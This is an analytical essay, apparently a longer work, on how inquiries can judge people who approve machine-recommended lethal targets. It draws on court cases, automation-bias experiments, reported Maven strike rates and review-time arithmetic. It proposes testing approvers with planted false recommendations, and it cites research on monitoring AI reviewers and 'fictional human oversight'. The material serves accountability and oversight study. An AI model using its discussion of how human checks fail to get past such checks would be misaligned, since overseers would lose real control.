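The person under investigation in the third case gave an order during a war, which makes his position closer to that of someone approving an air strike. On 3 September 2009 insurgents hijacked two fuel tankers in northern Afghanistan, and the tankers got stuck on a sandbank about seven kilometres from a German base at Kunduz. The base's commander, called Colonel K. in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Hanan v. Germany* (2021), had aircraft video of the tankers and the many people around them, and an informant who said that there were no civilians. American pilots suggested flying low over the tankers to scatter the crowd. The colonel refused, and at 1.49 a.m. the aircraft dropped two bombs. They killed two sons of Abdul Hanan, aged twelve and eight, and many other people. Nobody has established the total, but Germany paid the families of 91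 dead.

The German federal prosecutor decided that he had to clarify, in particular, how the colonel assessed the situation when he gave the order and how many people were killed or injured. The colonel said he had assumed that only insurgents were near the tankers, and the prosecutor found a good deal to support this. It was the middle of the night, the nearest village was at least 850 metres away, and insurgents dominated the area. The informant had been reliable a few days earlier, and his description matched the video. The colonel had checked with him in at least seven calls, which a captain handled. The others in the command post said they had made the same assumption, and the prosecutor found nothing in the radio traffic with the pilots to contradict it. He also noted that the colonel had taken care to avoid civilian casualties on earlier occasions.

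The prosecutor could not determine how many people the bombs had killed or injured. He thought about fifty was probable, and concluded that he could not infer from the number what the colonel had expected. He closed the investigation in April 2010. Hanan objected that nobody had questioned eyewitnesses or military experts about whether the colonel's information justified the order. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court replied that eyewitnesses to the air strike would have changed nothing. Nobody doubted that the strike had killed civilians, and the prosecutor had closed the case because he could not prove that the suspects knew for certain that it would.

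The Strasbourg court found unanimously that Germany had not violated the right to life, according to the press release reprinted in Blätter's *Die deutschen Ermittlungen zum Kunduz-Angriff waren ausreichend* (2021). WSWS (2021), a socialist news site that attacked the ruling, reports that the judges treated the colonel's state of mind as decisive and saw no need for testimony from Afghan victims or the pilots. It also reports that the judges thought it would have been better for independence if the colonel's subordinates had not carried out the first on-site assessment alone. Verfassungsblog's legal commentary *Tailoring the Jurisdiction of the ECHR* (2021) calls the finding of no violation unconvincing.

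Hanan's complaint shows what an inquiry can miss when it is built around one person's belief. Eyewitnesses could have described who was on the sandbank and why they had come, and some of the dead had probably come for free fuel. But the colonel did not know this, so it had little bearing on his guilt. Investigators can therefore carefully examine what the commander believed and still leave a father with few answers about how his sons came to be among the targets.

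### Judging an attack on what was known at the time

Humanitarian law has its own rule against judging attacks in hindsight. The German prosecutor in the Kunduz case stated that an attack on a military target is unlawful if the expected civilian harm was excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The test is what the attacker expected at the time of the attack, provided that expectation had an objective basis. The IDF relies on a similar principle when it objects to people judging its strikes by their results.

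Germany's then defence minister, Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg, drew the same contrast in parliament in December 2009. ECCHR, a human rights group that backed Hanan's case, quotes him as saying that the colonel had acted to the best of his knowledge and conscience, but that the strike was "militarily inappropriate from today's objective point of view". Under the rule, facts discovered only afterwards do not make the order unlawful.

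However, the prosecutor added that unforeseen civilian harm does count against a commander who failed to take feasible precautions that would have let him anticipate it. The prosecutor concluded that there had been no time for more reconnaissance at Kunduz, but an approver in front of a screen may have time to check further. Some of the Israeli analysts in Dwoskin's report could open the information behind a prediction with a double click. If an approver had time to do that and didn't, it would be odd to call the information unavailable.

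The international force in Afghanistan had rules of engagement that protected civilians more than the law required, and the prosecutor also held that any breach of them was irrelevant to whether the strike was lawful. An IDF directive requires analysts to verify each target independently. If other prosecutors took the same view, breaching this directive would not be enough to make a strike unlawful. They would also have to show that humanitarian law itself required the check.

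### "The system said so"

In the invented station case, the marksman is in much the same position as the soldiers in Gibraltar. He received an order, had seconds to act, and could not check the match himself, so a court following McCann would probably accept his belief. The duty officer's position is less clear, because she didn't shoot anyone but did turn a recommendation into an order.

Her lawyer could argue that she is covered too. She had followed her instructions, and the man on her screen was walking towards a threatened station. The soldiers in Gibraltar trusted a briefing, and the firearms officers at Stockwell trusted what they heard over the radio. It isn't obvious that a well-tested program deserves less trust than an excited voice on a police radio. From her position, her belief was honest and she had a reason for it. If the inquiry accepts this argument, it clears her, and the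 sister learns only that the officer believed the software.

The lawyer for the electrician's sister would point out how little of the belief was the officer's own. In each of the three real cases, the people who acted relied on someone else's identification but also had some information from the scene:

| Who acted | Whose identification they relied on | What they saw or checked themselves |
|---|---|---|
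| Soldiers in Gibraltar | The officials who briefed them, and G's report on the car | Hand movements that looked like attempts to press a button |
| Firearms officers at Stockwell | The surveillance team, over the radio | A man who stood up as they reached him |
| Colonel at Kunduz | An informant | Aerial video, and repeated questions to the informant |
| Duty officer in the station case | The software | Nothing that the log shows |

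What the soldiers and firearms officers saw misled them, but investigators could compare their accounts with those of other witnesses. At Stockwell they found a serious discrepancy. Both officers said that de Menezes was wearing a bulky jacket, while cameras had recorded him in a light denim one. If the duty officer looked at nothing, she has no observation of her own to compare with the footage.

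Her reasons may also have been poor even on the information she had. Suppose, as before, that four more alerts were waiting when she clicked, and that all five were for different men. The police were looking for one bomber, so at least four of the five alerts had to be wrong. She could have worked this out in nine seconds from what was on her screen. With nothing else to separate the five men, the chance that the electrician was the bomber was at most one in five, whatever the match score. If she noticed this, a court might doubt that she honestly believed he was the bomber. If she didn't, she may have had no belief about him and believed only that she was following her instructions.

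The time available to decide also matters. In the 2016 case, the European Court of Human Rights said it would not substitute its own assessment for that of an officer who had to react "in the heat of the moment" to a danger. This could cover an approval given while a suspected bomber is walking into a station. It is a weaker defence for someone like B., who approves an attack on a man who will be asleep at home that night.

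The majority in that case would probably have cleared the duty officer, since the threat seemed urgent and her employer had told her to trust the system. The three dissenters would have wanted objective grounds for her mistake, and might well have found none. An English criminal court would probably clear her, because the prosecution would have to disprove her claim that she believed the software, which is difficult when she did nothing that might have left evidence of her thinking. An approval given without checking anything can therefore be harder to prosecute than a careless one, in which an officer looked at the photographs and ignored an obvious difference.

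The sister's question remains unanswered whether the inquiry accepts or rejects the officer's belief. If it accepts the belief, the grounds came from the software and from whoever told the officer to rely on it. If it rejects the belief because she checked nothing, she has no better grounds to offer. Either way, investigators have to question the people who designed the procedure.

### The threshold, the staffing and the procedure

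McCann gives them a legal basis for doing so. A 91 per cent match is a working hypothesis, much like G's report of a suspect car bomb. By attaching a recommendation to shoot and telling its officers to approve anything above 90, the police force in effect turned the hypothesis into a certainty before the duty officer saw it. She was also passing information to a marksman who would shoot to kill, so the duty to take the greatest care covered her step. If her job left no room for that care, the people who designed it would have to explain why.

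Whoever set the threshold would need to explain what they thought it meant. A 91 per cent match measures how closely a person's data resemble the suspect's, not the chance that he is the suspect, which also depends on how many people the software compared. Suppose it compared 20,000 people that morning and wrongly scored one innocent person in every 5,000 above 90. It would flag four innocent people, so even if it also flagged the bomber, only one alert in five would be right. A stricter threshold that wrongly flagged one person in 50,000 would produce, on average, fewer than one false alert a morning, but the software might also miss the bomber more often.

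An inquiry would therefore need the error rates, the number of people compared, and the tests behind both figures. It would also need to know which other thresholds the police force had considered, who chose 90, and what they told the approvers about false alerts. Documents matter because memories of a briefing can differ, as they did in Gibraltar over the timer. If the training slides described a score of 90 as "confirmed", investigators would have found where an uncertain match came to be presented as certain.

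The staffing might explain the nine seconds. At Stockwell, officers had little time on the train because of decisions the police had made hours earlier. Surveillance teams were in place outside de Menezes's building by 6.04 a.m., but the firearms team meant to support them did not deploy until after 9.30. Eight people had left the building before him, and the police had stopped none of them. When he came out, nobody was there to stop him on the five-minute walk to the bus. In the station case, investigators would want the duty rosters, the number of alerts per officer and any estimate of how long a proper check takes. They should also ask what happened to officers who worked more slowly. If the force put one person on the desk and expected her to handle forty alerts an hour, its staffing left her an average of 90 seconds for each.

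An approval procedure can keep doubts from reaching the person who decides. The surveillance officers' doubts about de Menezes never reached the commander, and software can similarly lose doubts if it reduces a blurred photograph and a conflicting phone location to a single score. The inquiry would need to see the screen exactly as the officer saw it, and to learn whether she could open the underlying evidence, ask a colleague, or choose something between approval and rejection. A constable could perhaps have stopped the electrician two streets from the station and looked in his bag, but if the only buttons were "approve" and "reject", someone had ruled out that option in advance.

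Planners can also object to being judged in hindsight, and the dissenters in McCann would have wanted the inquiry to judge them on what they knew when they set the threshold. But planners usually have weeks to find out more and can run tests before anyone's life depends on the result, so they cannot easily argue that they acted in the heat of the moment.

Punishing them is difficult because English law requires prosecutors to prove gross negligence manslaughter against a particular officer, and they cannot add up the failings of several people. After de Menezes's death they instead prosecuted the office of the Metropolitan Police Commissioner, as an employer, under health and safety law. A jury convicted it, and it had to pay a £175,000 fine and £385,000 in costs. The British government told the Strasbourg court that blaming the last link in the chain could divert attention from problems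 in the system. Judge López Guerra, the fourth dissenter, answered that "organisations do not act independently of their members" and that investigators should have pursued the individuals behind the failures. The trial still had some value for someone who wants an explanation, because the prosecution set out nineteen separate failings, far more than a trial of the two men who fired would probably have covered.

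An inquiry might also be unable to get the documents. In Gibraltar, official certificates protecting the public interest prevented the inquest from examining the soldiers' training in detail, and most of the factual information in the Kunduz investigation was classified. A state could try to withhold a targeting threshold in the same way, arguing that an enemy who knew it could learn to stay below it. It is also unclear whether the Court would examine the planning of an air strike in war as closely as it examined the operation in Gibraltar, because Hanan's complaint was about Germany's investigation and did not require the Court to decide this.

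Even if the planners cooperated fully, they could explain only why the police would shoot a person with a score of 91. To find out why the electrician got that score, investigators would need the phone locations, number plates and camera images that the software used that morning, and the version of the program that compared them. With those, they might find, for example, that the program had misread one digit of a number plate and so placed his van outside the bomber's flat.

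## Do people check a machine's recommendation, and does the pace leave them time?

An officer who opened the camera image could notice that the software had misread the electrician's number plate. The argument for a human approver rests on the assumption that people catch such errors often enough to matter. Researchers have tested part of that assumption by giving people a task and machine advice that was deliberately wrong some of the time.

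### Identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. The samples represented each country's adults, except in China and Russia, where they represented only adults in cities. The experiment had four steps:

1. Participants learned which features to look for, such as the shape of the wing tips and the tail. They practised on five clear pictures with no time limit, and found out after each one whether they were right.
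2. They then judged ten more pictures, with either 10 or 7 seconds for each. The researchers had partly or completely hidden some of the features.
3. After most answers, participants received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. Chance determined whether the advice was right, and whether the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested or as still in testing.
4. Participants kept their answer or changed it.

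Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's study changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. When the adviser was a machine, Horowitz and Kahn estimate that the rate was 20 per cent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25 per cent among those with a moderate background, and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. They conclude that a little familiarity makes people overconfident in AI, and that people who know more rely on it more appropriately.

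The fall to 16 per cent depends on very few people. Three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on an index of AI background, where the highest score was 0.86, and only 25 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly. Changing an answer also doesn't necessarily show automation bias, since much of the advice was right and some people used it to correct a mistake.

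Most participants had little skill at the task themselves. They got an average of 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, compared with 2.5 expected from guessing. People who got all five right changed their answers on a machine's advice about 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for people who got none right. Participants also changed their answers slightly more often in the harder rounds.

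### The same task at West Point

Approvers are usually trained, so they may behave differently from the general public. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

The main comparison used only the easier rounds with machine advice, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the machine's advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds (20 of 516), and the matched public did so in 9.0 per cent (143 of 1,592).

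Both percentages understate how often people followed wrong advice, because the totals appear to include rounds in which the machine was right. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved machine advice, so the expected number of easier rounds with machine advice is about 524, close to 516. Kahn and colleagues found rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public when they looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups.

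Even these rates include rounds in which a participant had already made the same mistake as the machine, so there was no disagreement to resolve. If first answers were right as often as in the practice rounds (77 per cent of the time for cadets and 52 per cent for the public), cadets switched to the machine's answer in about 11 per cent of the disagreements in which the machine was wrong, and the public in about 35 per cent. These estimates are rough because the practice rounds had clearer pictures and no time limit.

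Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct machine advice in 44.4 per cent of the rounds, and the public in 45.1 per cent, which they call algorithm aversion. If about half of the advice was correct, these figures would mean that people rejected nearly nine in ten pieces of correct advice, which seems far too many. The count probably includes everyone who did not change their answer, including people who were right from the start. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer.

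An approver who overrules the machine isn't necessarily safer than one who defers to it, because overruling a correct recommendation can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

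It is unclear why the cadets did better. The cadets knew more about AI, but the gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for this and for practice scores. Military education may explain the gap, though Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove this. The cadets were also volunteers who received a little course credit, and 55 per cent of those invited did not complete the survey. The public had taken the survey three years earlier.

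Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser, human or machine, as extensively tested. The description made little difference to the matched members of the public. The cadets' response was sensible if the description was true, but it suggests that trained officers may rely heavily on what their superiors tell them about testing. The Israeli officers who described Lavender had heard that it was right 90 per cent of the time.

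### Decisions to kill on random advice

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had participants decide whether to kill in a simulated drone mission, a decision the aircraft experiments did not include. They also reminded participants that mistakes could kill children.

In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight pictures for about two-thirds of a second each. A symbol on each picture marked it as containing enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. They could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

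Holbrook and colleagues ran the experiment twice, first in a laboratory and then online:

| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed their decision about killing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

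The online participants' final answers were less accurate than random guessing. Their first answers were usually right, so a robot that contradicted them was usually wrong.

The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. Its humanlike appearance made little difference. Participants still changed their identifications in 65.1 per cent of disagreements with an online version that looked like a machine and gave its verdict only in a text box.

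People who kept their answer became about 16 percentage points more confident in it when the robot agreed, although its agreement was random. A real approver might therefore truthfully tell an inquiry that she had been sure of the target, when much of her certainty came from the machine's agreement.

These reversal rates are much higher than those in the aircraft experiments. One possible reason is that the symbol had disappeared, so participants could check the robot's answer only against a faint memory. In the easier aircraft rounds, participants could compare the wings and tail with a guide. Holbrook and colleagues' confidence ratings support this explanation. In the laboratory, people who kept their first answer when the robot disagreed had rated their confidence in it at 66 per cent on average, compared with 49 per cent for those who changed it. But the two tasks differ in many other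 ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

If it holds, it matters a lot for an approver like B., because his check gave him no independent evidence about whether a man was a militant, and so could not have given him the confidence to disagree with Lavender.

Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military procedures for identifying threats, and recommend repeating the work with soldiers and police officers. Their experiment also had no human adviser for comparison. People who are unsure often defer to a confident colleague too, so the experiment can't show that participants trusted the machine more than they would have trusted a person.

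### Cadets with a robot colleague

A later study, *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), did compare robot and human advisers. In it, 62 American cadets worked with one or the other for three months. The adviser helped them gather intelligence, analyse threats and validate targets in a realistic command exercise.

At the end, each cadet faced a dilemma about an imaginary war, with five options ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers and saving all the civilians to the reverse. The adviser then recommended in writing that they minimise total deaths, which here meant sacrificing the civilians. Thirty of the 62 cadets changed their answer, including 20 of the 41 with a robot adviser and 10 of the 21 with a human one. When the adviser next recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed their answer again.

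The robot and the human had about the same influence, but the groups were so small that Tossell and colleagues could have missed a moderate difference. Every cadet received the advice, so it's also unclear how many would have changed their minds without it, simply because someone asked them again. The dilemma had no correct answer, so following the advice was not necessarily an error. The result is still evidence against the idea that months of experience with an adviser, or a military education, makes people hard to sway. It also suggests that replacing the software with a human analyst might not make an approver more independent.

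### What the experiments leave out

In all four studies, participants gave their own answer before they received any advice. This lets researchers measure how advice changes a judgment, but it also means that every participant has already formed one. Approvers of machine-recommended targets usually see the recommendation first and may never form a view of their own. The studies therefore show how well people defend an assessment they have already made, but not how often people make one when they could simply click "approve".

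The participants also judged only ten aircraft, twelve pictures or a single dilemma, depending on the study, whereas B. said he checked dozens of targets a day. The results therefore don't show how attention declines over a long shift.

A long run of correct recommendations could make approvers more likely to miss a wrong one. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people make more automation-bias errors when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. In the experiments, the advice was wrong about half the time. If a real system is wrong once in fifty recommendations, an approver may see no obvious mistake all morning and stop checking before the first one appears.

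The participants also had no commander waiting for an answer. A cadet who rejected the advice did not have to explain the delay or worry about being the slowest officer on the desk. None of the experiments rewarded people for approving more targets.

None of the researchers ordered participants to accept the machine's output, either. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an army instructs its staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from that decision rather than from automation bias. They suggest testing such instructions in laboratory experiments with teams. The Israeli officers described something close to such an instruction, so B. may have had no bias towards machines. An officer who would have caught every error in the aircraft experiment might still approve a target in 20 seconds if his orders were to look no further.

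The results therefore cannot establish the rate of rubber-stamping in war. Low rates among cadets give some reason to hope that trained people will resist bad advice when they can check it. But that ability is of little use if the procedure doesn't require a check or there is no time for one.

### How to calculate the time for each target

The time available depends on a few quantities:

**minutes per target = (reviewers × minutes on duty) ÷ (targets × reviews per target)**

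Suppose a force attacks 1,000 targets in 24 hours, with twenty reviewers on duty throughout, and each target gets one reviewer. Together the reviewers have 20 × 1,440 = 28,800 minutes, or 28.8 minutes per target. If a single commander has to sign every approval, he has about 86 seconds for each.

These illustrative figures assume that all the work happens within the 24 hours and that reviewers work without breaks, even for sleep. In practice, forces prepare many targets beforehand. If the twenty reviewers worked twelve-hour shifts, with ten on duty at a time, they would have 14.4 minutes per target. Requiring two reviews of each target would halve that again, to 7.2 minutes per review. Two reviews is a reasonable requirement. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, British doctrine has a legal adviser consider whether a strike would be lawful and a policy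 adviser consider whether it would be wise.

Reviewers also have less time per target than the average during busy periods. If 300 of the 1,000 targets came up within two hours, twenty reviewers would have eight minutes for each, even if they had nothing to do for much of the night.

The same article states that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds for each targeting decision. That is true only if one person makes all the decisions in turn. Ten commanders who split the targets evenly would each have over 14 minutes per decision. The time available therefore depends on how many people could approve a strike.

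The formula gives the most time reviewers could have spent on the average target, so it can disprove some claims, such as that twenty reviewers examined every target for an hour that day. Reviewers may have used less time than they had, as B. apparently did.

### The Maven Smart System and the Iran campaign

The Maven Smart System is the American system most closely associated with this pace. The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts search drone footage, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). The system now combines satellite images, other sensor data and information about troops, and presents commanders with ways to attack a target. The software company Palantir is its main contractor.

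Use of Maven has spread quickly. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* reports more than 20,000 military users by mid-2025, and *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) cites a Pentagon official's figure of more than 100,000. Most of these users probably don't approve targets, since the military also uses Maven for tasks such as managing supplies.

Approvers have some reason to check Maven's output. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that in early tests Maven identified tanks correctly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell to 30 per cent in snow. The current version may be much better. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early American experiments with military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that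 the AI had reduced civilian harm.

Maven can also reduce the number of people involved. Kahn and colleagues report that twenty soldiers using it performed about as well as a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. At 1,000 targets a day, a staff of 2,000 would have up to 48 hours of combined working time per target, compared with 28.8 minutes for a staff of twenty. Not all of the 2,000 were checking targets, and software can probably do much of their work safely. But if the smaller staff also has to catch the software's mistakes, it has far less time for each target.

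The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports more than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours and 13,000 by the end of the first month. The first figure is widely reported, and Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) attributes it to the Washington Post. NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* (2026) reports about 900 strikes in the first 12 hours.

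Military officials have given similar numbers. General Michael Kurilla, who led US Central Command until 2025, said the command had built a system that could "dynamically prosecute over a thousand targets every 24 hours", and that his successor was using it against Iran (Lyngaas, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, CNN, May 2026). The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer also said in a sworn declaration that Maven had helped US forces strike 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours. Just Security reports that he made the declaration in June for a lawsuit involving the AI company xAI.

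The pace later slowed. Newsmax cites an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that the American campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks.

Applying the same calculation to these figures gives the following times, again assuming one review per target and no preparation beforehand:

| Published figure | Who states it | Twenty reviewers, minutes per target | One person signing everything |
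|---|---|---|---|
| About 900 strikes in 12 hours | NDTV | 16 | 48 seconds |
| More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours | The Washington Post, O'Connor and others | Under 29 | Under 86 seconds |
| 2,000 targets in 96 hours | Pentagon AI chief, under oath | 58 | 2 min 53 s |
| 300 to 500 targets a day | Center for Strategic and International Studies | 58 to 96 | 2 min 53 s to 4 min 48 s |
| 13,000 targets in the first month | O'Connor | 62 | 3 min 6 s |

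The number of reviewers is invented, because none of the published figures includes a count of the people who reviewed the targets. With 200 reviewers, the times in the third column would be ten times as long.

The totals are also hard to reconcile. Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, a Bulgarian report, cites Central Command for a figure of more than 6,000 targets by the third week. Reaching 13,000 from there by the end of the month would have taken about 540 to 1,000 targets a day, more than the think tank's estimate. The larger total may include Israeli strikes, or the sources may count targets differently. Investigators would want the military's own log before relying on any of these averages.

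According to Just Security, the first-day total was reportedly ten times the number of targets the US military could process before Maven. Staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine separate systems, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in a video that Lyngaas describes. If Maven removed only that work, analysts could handle more targets and still examine each one as carefully as before.

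O'Connor reports that former officials think people may be unable to keep up. One of them, Steven Feldstein, told him that the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible. Lyngaas reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators "humans make decisions". Hegseth and the former officials could both be right, since a person who can't keep up can still approve the machine's recommendations.

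### A short approval after a long analysis

A military officer could reasonably object that the time spent on the final approval means very little, since a commander might need only a minute to approve an attack on an airfield that analysts had studied for years.

There is some evidence of this kind of preparation before the Iran campaign. News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), which summarises the Washington Post's reporting, reports that Maven produced hundreds of possible targets while the military was still planning the strikes. The system supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The people involved therefore had more time to examine these targets than the first day's pace implies.

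Suppose that 600 of the first 1,000 targets were already on file, each after four hours of human analysis. Fifty analysts could do those 2,400 hours of work in six eight-hour days. With twenty reviewers on duty for the first 24 hours, each of the 400 new targets could get 72 minutes of one reviewer's time. On these assumptions, a force could strike 1,000 targets in a day without rushing the analysis of any of them.

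The objection is right that nobody can infer a rubber stamp from 86 seconds. But the earlier work gives human reasons for an approval only if people did that work. A target that software generated in January and a commander approved in February may have sat on file for weeks without anyone looking at it. A News also reports a source's claim that Maven and Claude, the AI model built into it, let commanders go from weeks of preparation to near-real-time decisions. If so, some targets may have had very little earlier analysis of any kind.

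Kurilla's word "dynamically" also suggests this, since American forces use the term "dynamic targeting" for targets they identify too late to include in the planned strikes. He may have meant the word more loosely.

Earlier analysis can also go out of date. A barracks may have become a clinic since someone last checked, and press reports attribute the strike on a school in Minab to old intelligence. The longer a target has been on file, the more the final reviewer needs to check whether anything has changed, which could mean getting a new image and waiting for an analyst to examine it. A reviewer with eighty-six seconds may have time to read the analyst's conclusion, but is unlikely to have time to get a new image and have it examined.

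The final approver may also see only what the earlier stages left in. War on the Rocks calls this a "triage trap", in which software determines which options reach a commander. Just Security doubts that people exercise meaningful control if they approve the final output without examining the data and assumptions behind it. A commander can rely on good staff work without repeating all of it, as commanders did long before Maven, but he needs to know whether a person did that work. The senior Israeli commanders in Dwoskin's report did not know.

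Two approvals that took the same time can deserve different treatment. Suppose a commander spends 86 seconds approving a strike on an airfield that three analysts have examined, and 86 seconds approving one on a house that software flagged that afternoon. His log entries would look identical. Investigators could question the analysts about the airfield and look at the images they used. No other person had assessed the house, so investigators would have to ask what the commander looked at during those 86 seconds.

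## How can a real review be told from a rubber stamp?

A log that records only names and times would look the same for an airfield that three analysts had examined as for a house that nobody had examined. Investigators can learn more by reviewing several hundred of an approver's decisions together, provided they can find out which recommendations were wrong.

Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. If an approver accepts them all, 10 per cent of the approved targets are wrong, the same share as before her review, so her approval is no evidence that a target was right.

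A second approver rejects 50 of the 100 wrong recommendations and, by mistake, 45 of the 900 right ones. Of the 905 targets she approves, 50 are errors, or 5.5 per cent. She approves 95 per cent of the right recommendations and 50 per cent of the wrong ones, so she is 1.9 times as likely to approve a right recommendation as a wrong one. This ratio measures how much information an approval carries, and a ratio of 1 means that it carries none.

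| What the approver does | Wrong ones rejected | Right ones rejected | Errors among approved targets | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 1.0 |
| Assesses each target, with mistakes | 50 | 45 | 50 of 905 (5.5%) | 1.9 |
| Rejects every tenth one without reading it | 10 | 90 | 90 of 900 (10%) | 1.0 |
| Checks only that the target is male | 20 | 0 | 80 of 980 (8.2%) | 1.25 |

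The last row uses the earlier example based on B.'s check.

Even the approver who assesses each target lets 50 errors through. If one of those 50 people dies, investigators know that she usually caught half the errors, but not what she looked at in this case. The ratio describes her habits, so it can't give investigators a reason for this particular approval that they could examine. But if her ratio was close to 1, they have little cause to expect such a reason behind any of her approvals.

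### Why the refusal rate is not enough

A low refusal rate does not by itself show that an approver is a rubber stamp, because the software may have made few errors, and errors are harder to count than refusals. An approver who refuses two recommendations in 1,000 has done her job perfectly if those two were the software's only mistakes. An army can therefore answer any complaint about a low refusal rate by saying that its software is accurate.

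A separate measurement of accuracy can show whether a low refusal rate is due to good recommendations. The Israeli manual check reportedly found that about 10 per cent of Lavender's targets were wrong. An approver who refused two of 1,000 targets on such a list would have caught at most two of about 100 errors, however carefully she considered each one. This comparison is valid only if the error rate comes from the same list the approver reviewed.

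An approver who is assessing recommendations should refuse more of them if the army lowers its threshold and more of them are wrong. *Counting the Bandages*, a 2026 paper on checking other people's drafts, found a similar response in an AI model that reviewed drafts about company accounts. When told the true error rate, the model checked more as the rate rose. If refusals on a targeting desk stayed at two in 1,000 after the threshold fell, investigators should ask whether anyone was assessing the targets and whether anyone had told the approvers about the change.

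### Planting false recommendations

A more reliable method is to plant false recommendations in the queue. The tester alters some real files so that the evidence no longer supports the recommendation, then counts how many the approver rejects. The result doesn't depend on the software's accuracy, because the tester knows the right answers. The test also needs recommendations known to be correct, since an approver who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

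Other fields already check reliability with cases whose answers are known. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a paper on how AI companies supervise their systems, cites laboratories that must test samples with known but undisclosed results alongside real patient samples or face sanctions. It recommends that AI companies measure how reliably their human reviewers catch problems. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for checking AI judgment in science, introduces one known error into a verified answer and compares the AI's response to a neutral request with its response to an explicit request for an audit. The same comparison would be useful for testing people who approve targets. An approver who finds the errors only when told to look for them can review a recommendation but does not normally do so.

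A small test can expose a rubber stamp. If an approver accepts all 20 planted errors, she probably catches fewer than 14 per cent of such errors. At 60 targets a day, with one planted error in every 50, this test would take about 17 days.

Someone could attack a planted target, so testers would have to invent the person and the house, or use a copy of the system with no link to the forces that carry out strikes. The planted errors must also resemble the software's real ones. B. would presumably have rejected every planted woman but approved every planted policeman, so a test that used only women would have given him a perfect score.

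Investigators could also run the test after a death, with the same approver, the same screen and the same number of seconds. She would know about the test and take more care than usual, so a good result would be weak evidence that she reviewed targets carefully on the day of the strike. A bad result would be stronger evidence, because if she could not pick out the wrong targets when she was trying to, she probably wasn't doing so on an ordinary shift.

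### Time, files and the freedom to refuse

Without a test, investigators have to rely on indirect signs, such as how long the approver had the file open. A very short time can rule out a review, but a long time doesn't prove that one happened, because the approver may have been on the phone.

People can review faster without becoming less accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of showing people what an AI agent had done. With a new display, participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. An approver's confidence is therefore poor evidence of how well she checked.

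Investigators would learn more from a record of the files the approver opened. If she never opened the camera images, her assessment cannot have depended on what they showed. In the experiment on company accounts, the AI reviewer could look up one line at a time. With one lookup it caught about a third of the planted errors, and with nine it caught all of them, because it never missed an error on a line it checked. *Counting the Bandages* warns that the test shows nothing directly about people, who could easily open a blurred photograph and miss the difference. Still, investigators can at least ask the approver about what she could have noticed in the files she opened.

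A reviewer also needs the power to refuse. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer lacks the time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentives to exercise independent judgment in practice. The paper recommends testing for these directly. On a targeting desk, investigators could ask whether an approver needed a superior's permission to refuse, whether refused targets went to the next shift, and what happened to people who refused often. A few past refusals that commanders accepted, with the reasons for them, would be good evidence that approvers could refuse.

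Research offers no firm cut-offs for any of these signs. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most work on the subject as either conceptual or limited to controlled studies of mostly artificial tasks. An investigator can't use that work to decide how long someone on a targeting desk must spend, or how many files they must open, for an approval to count as a real review.

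### Doctors who signed in 1.2 seconds

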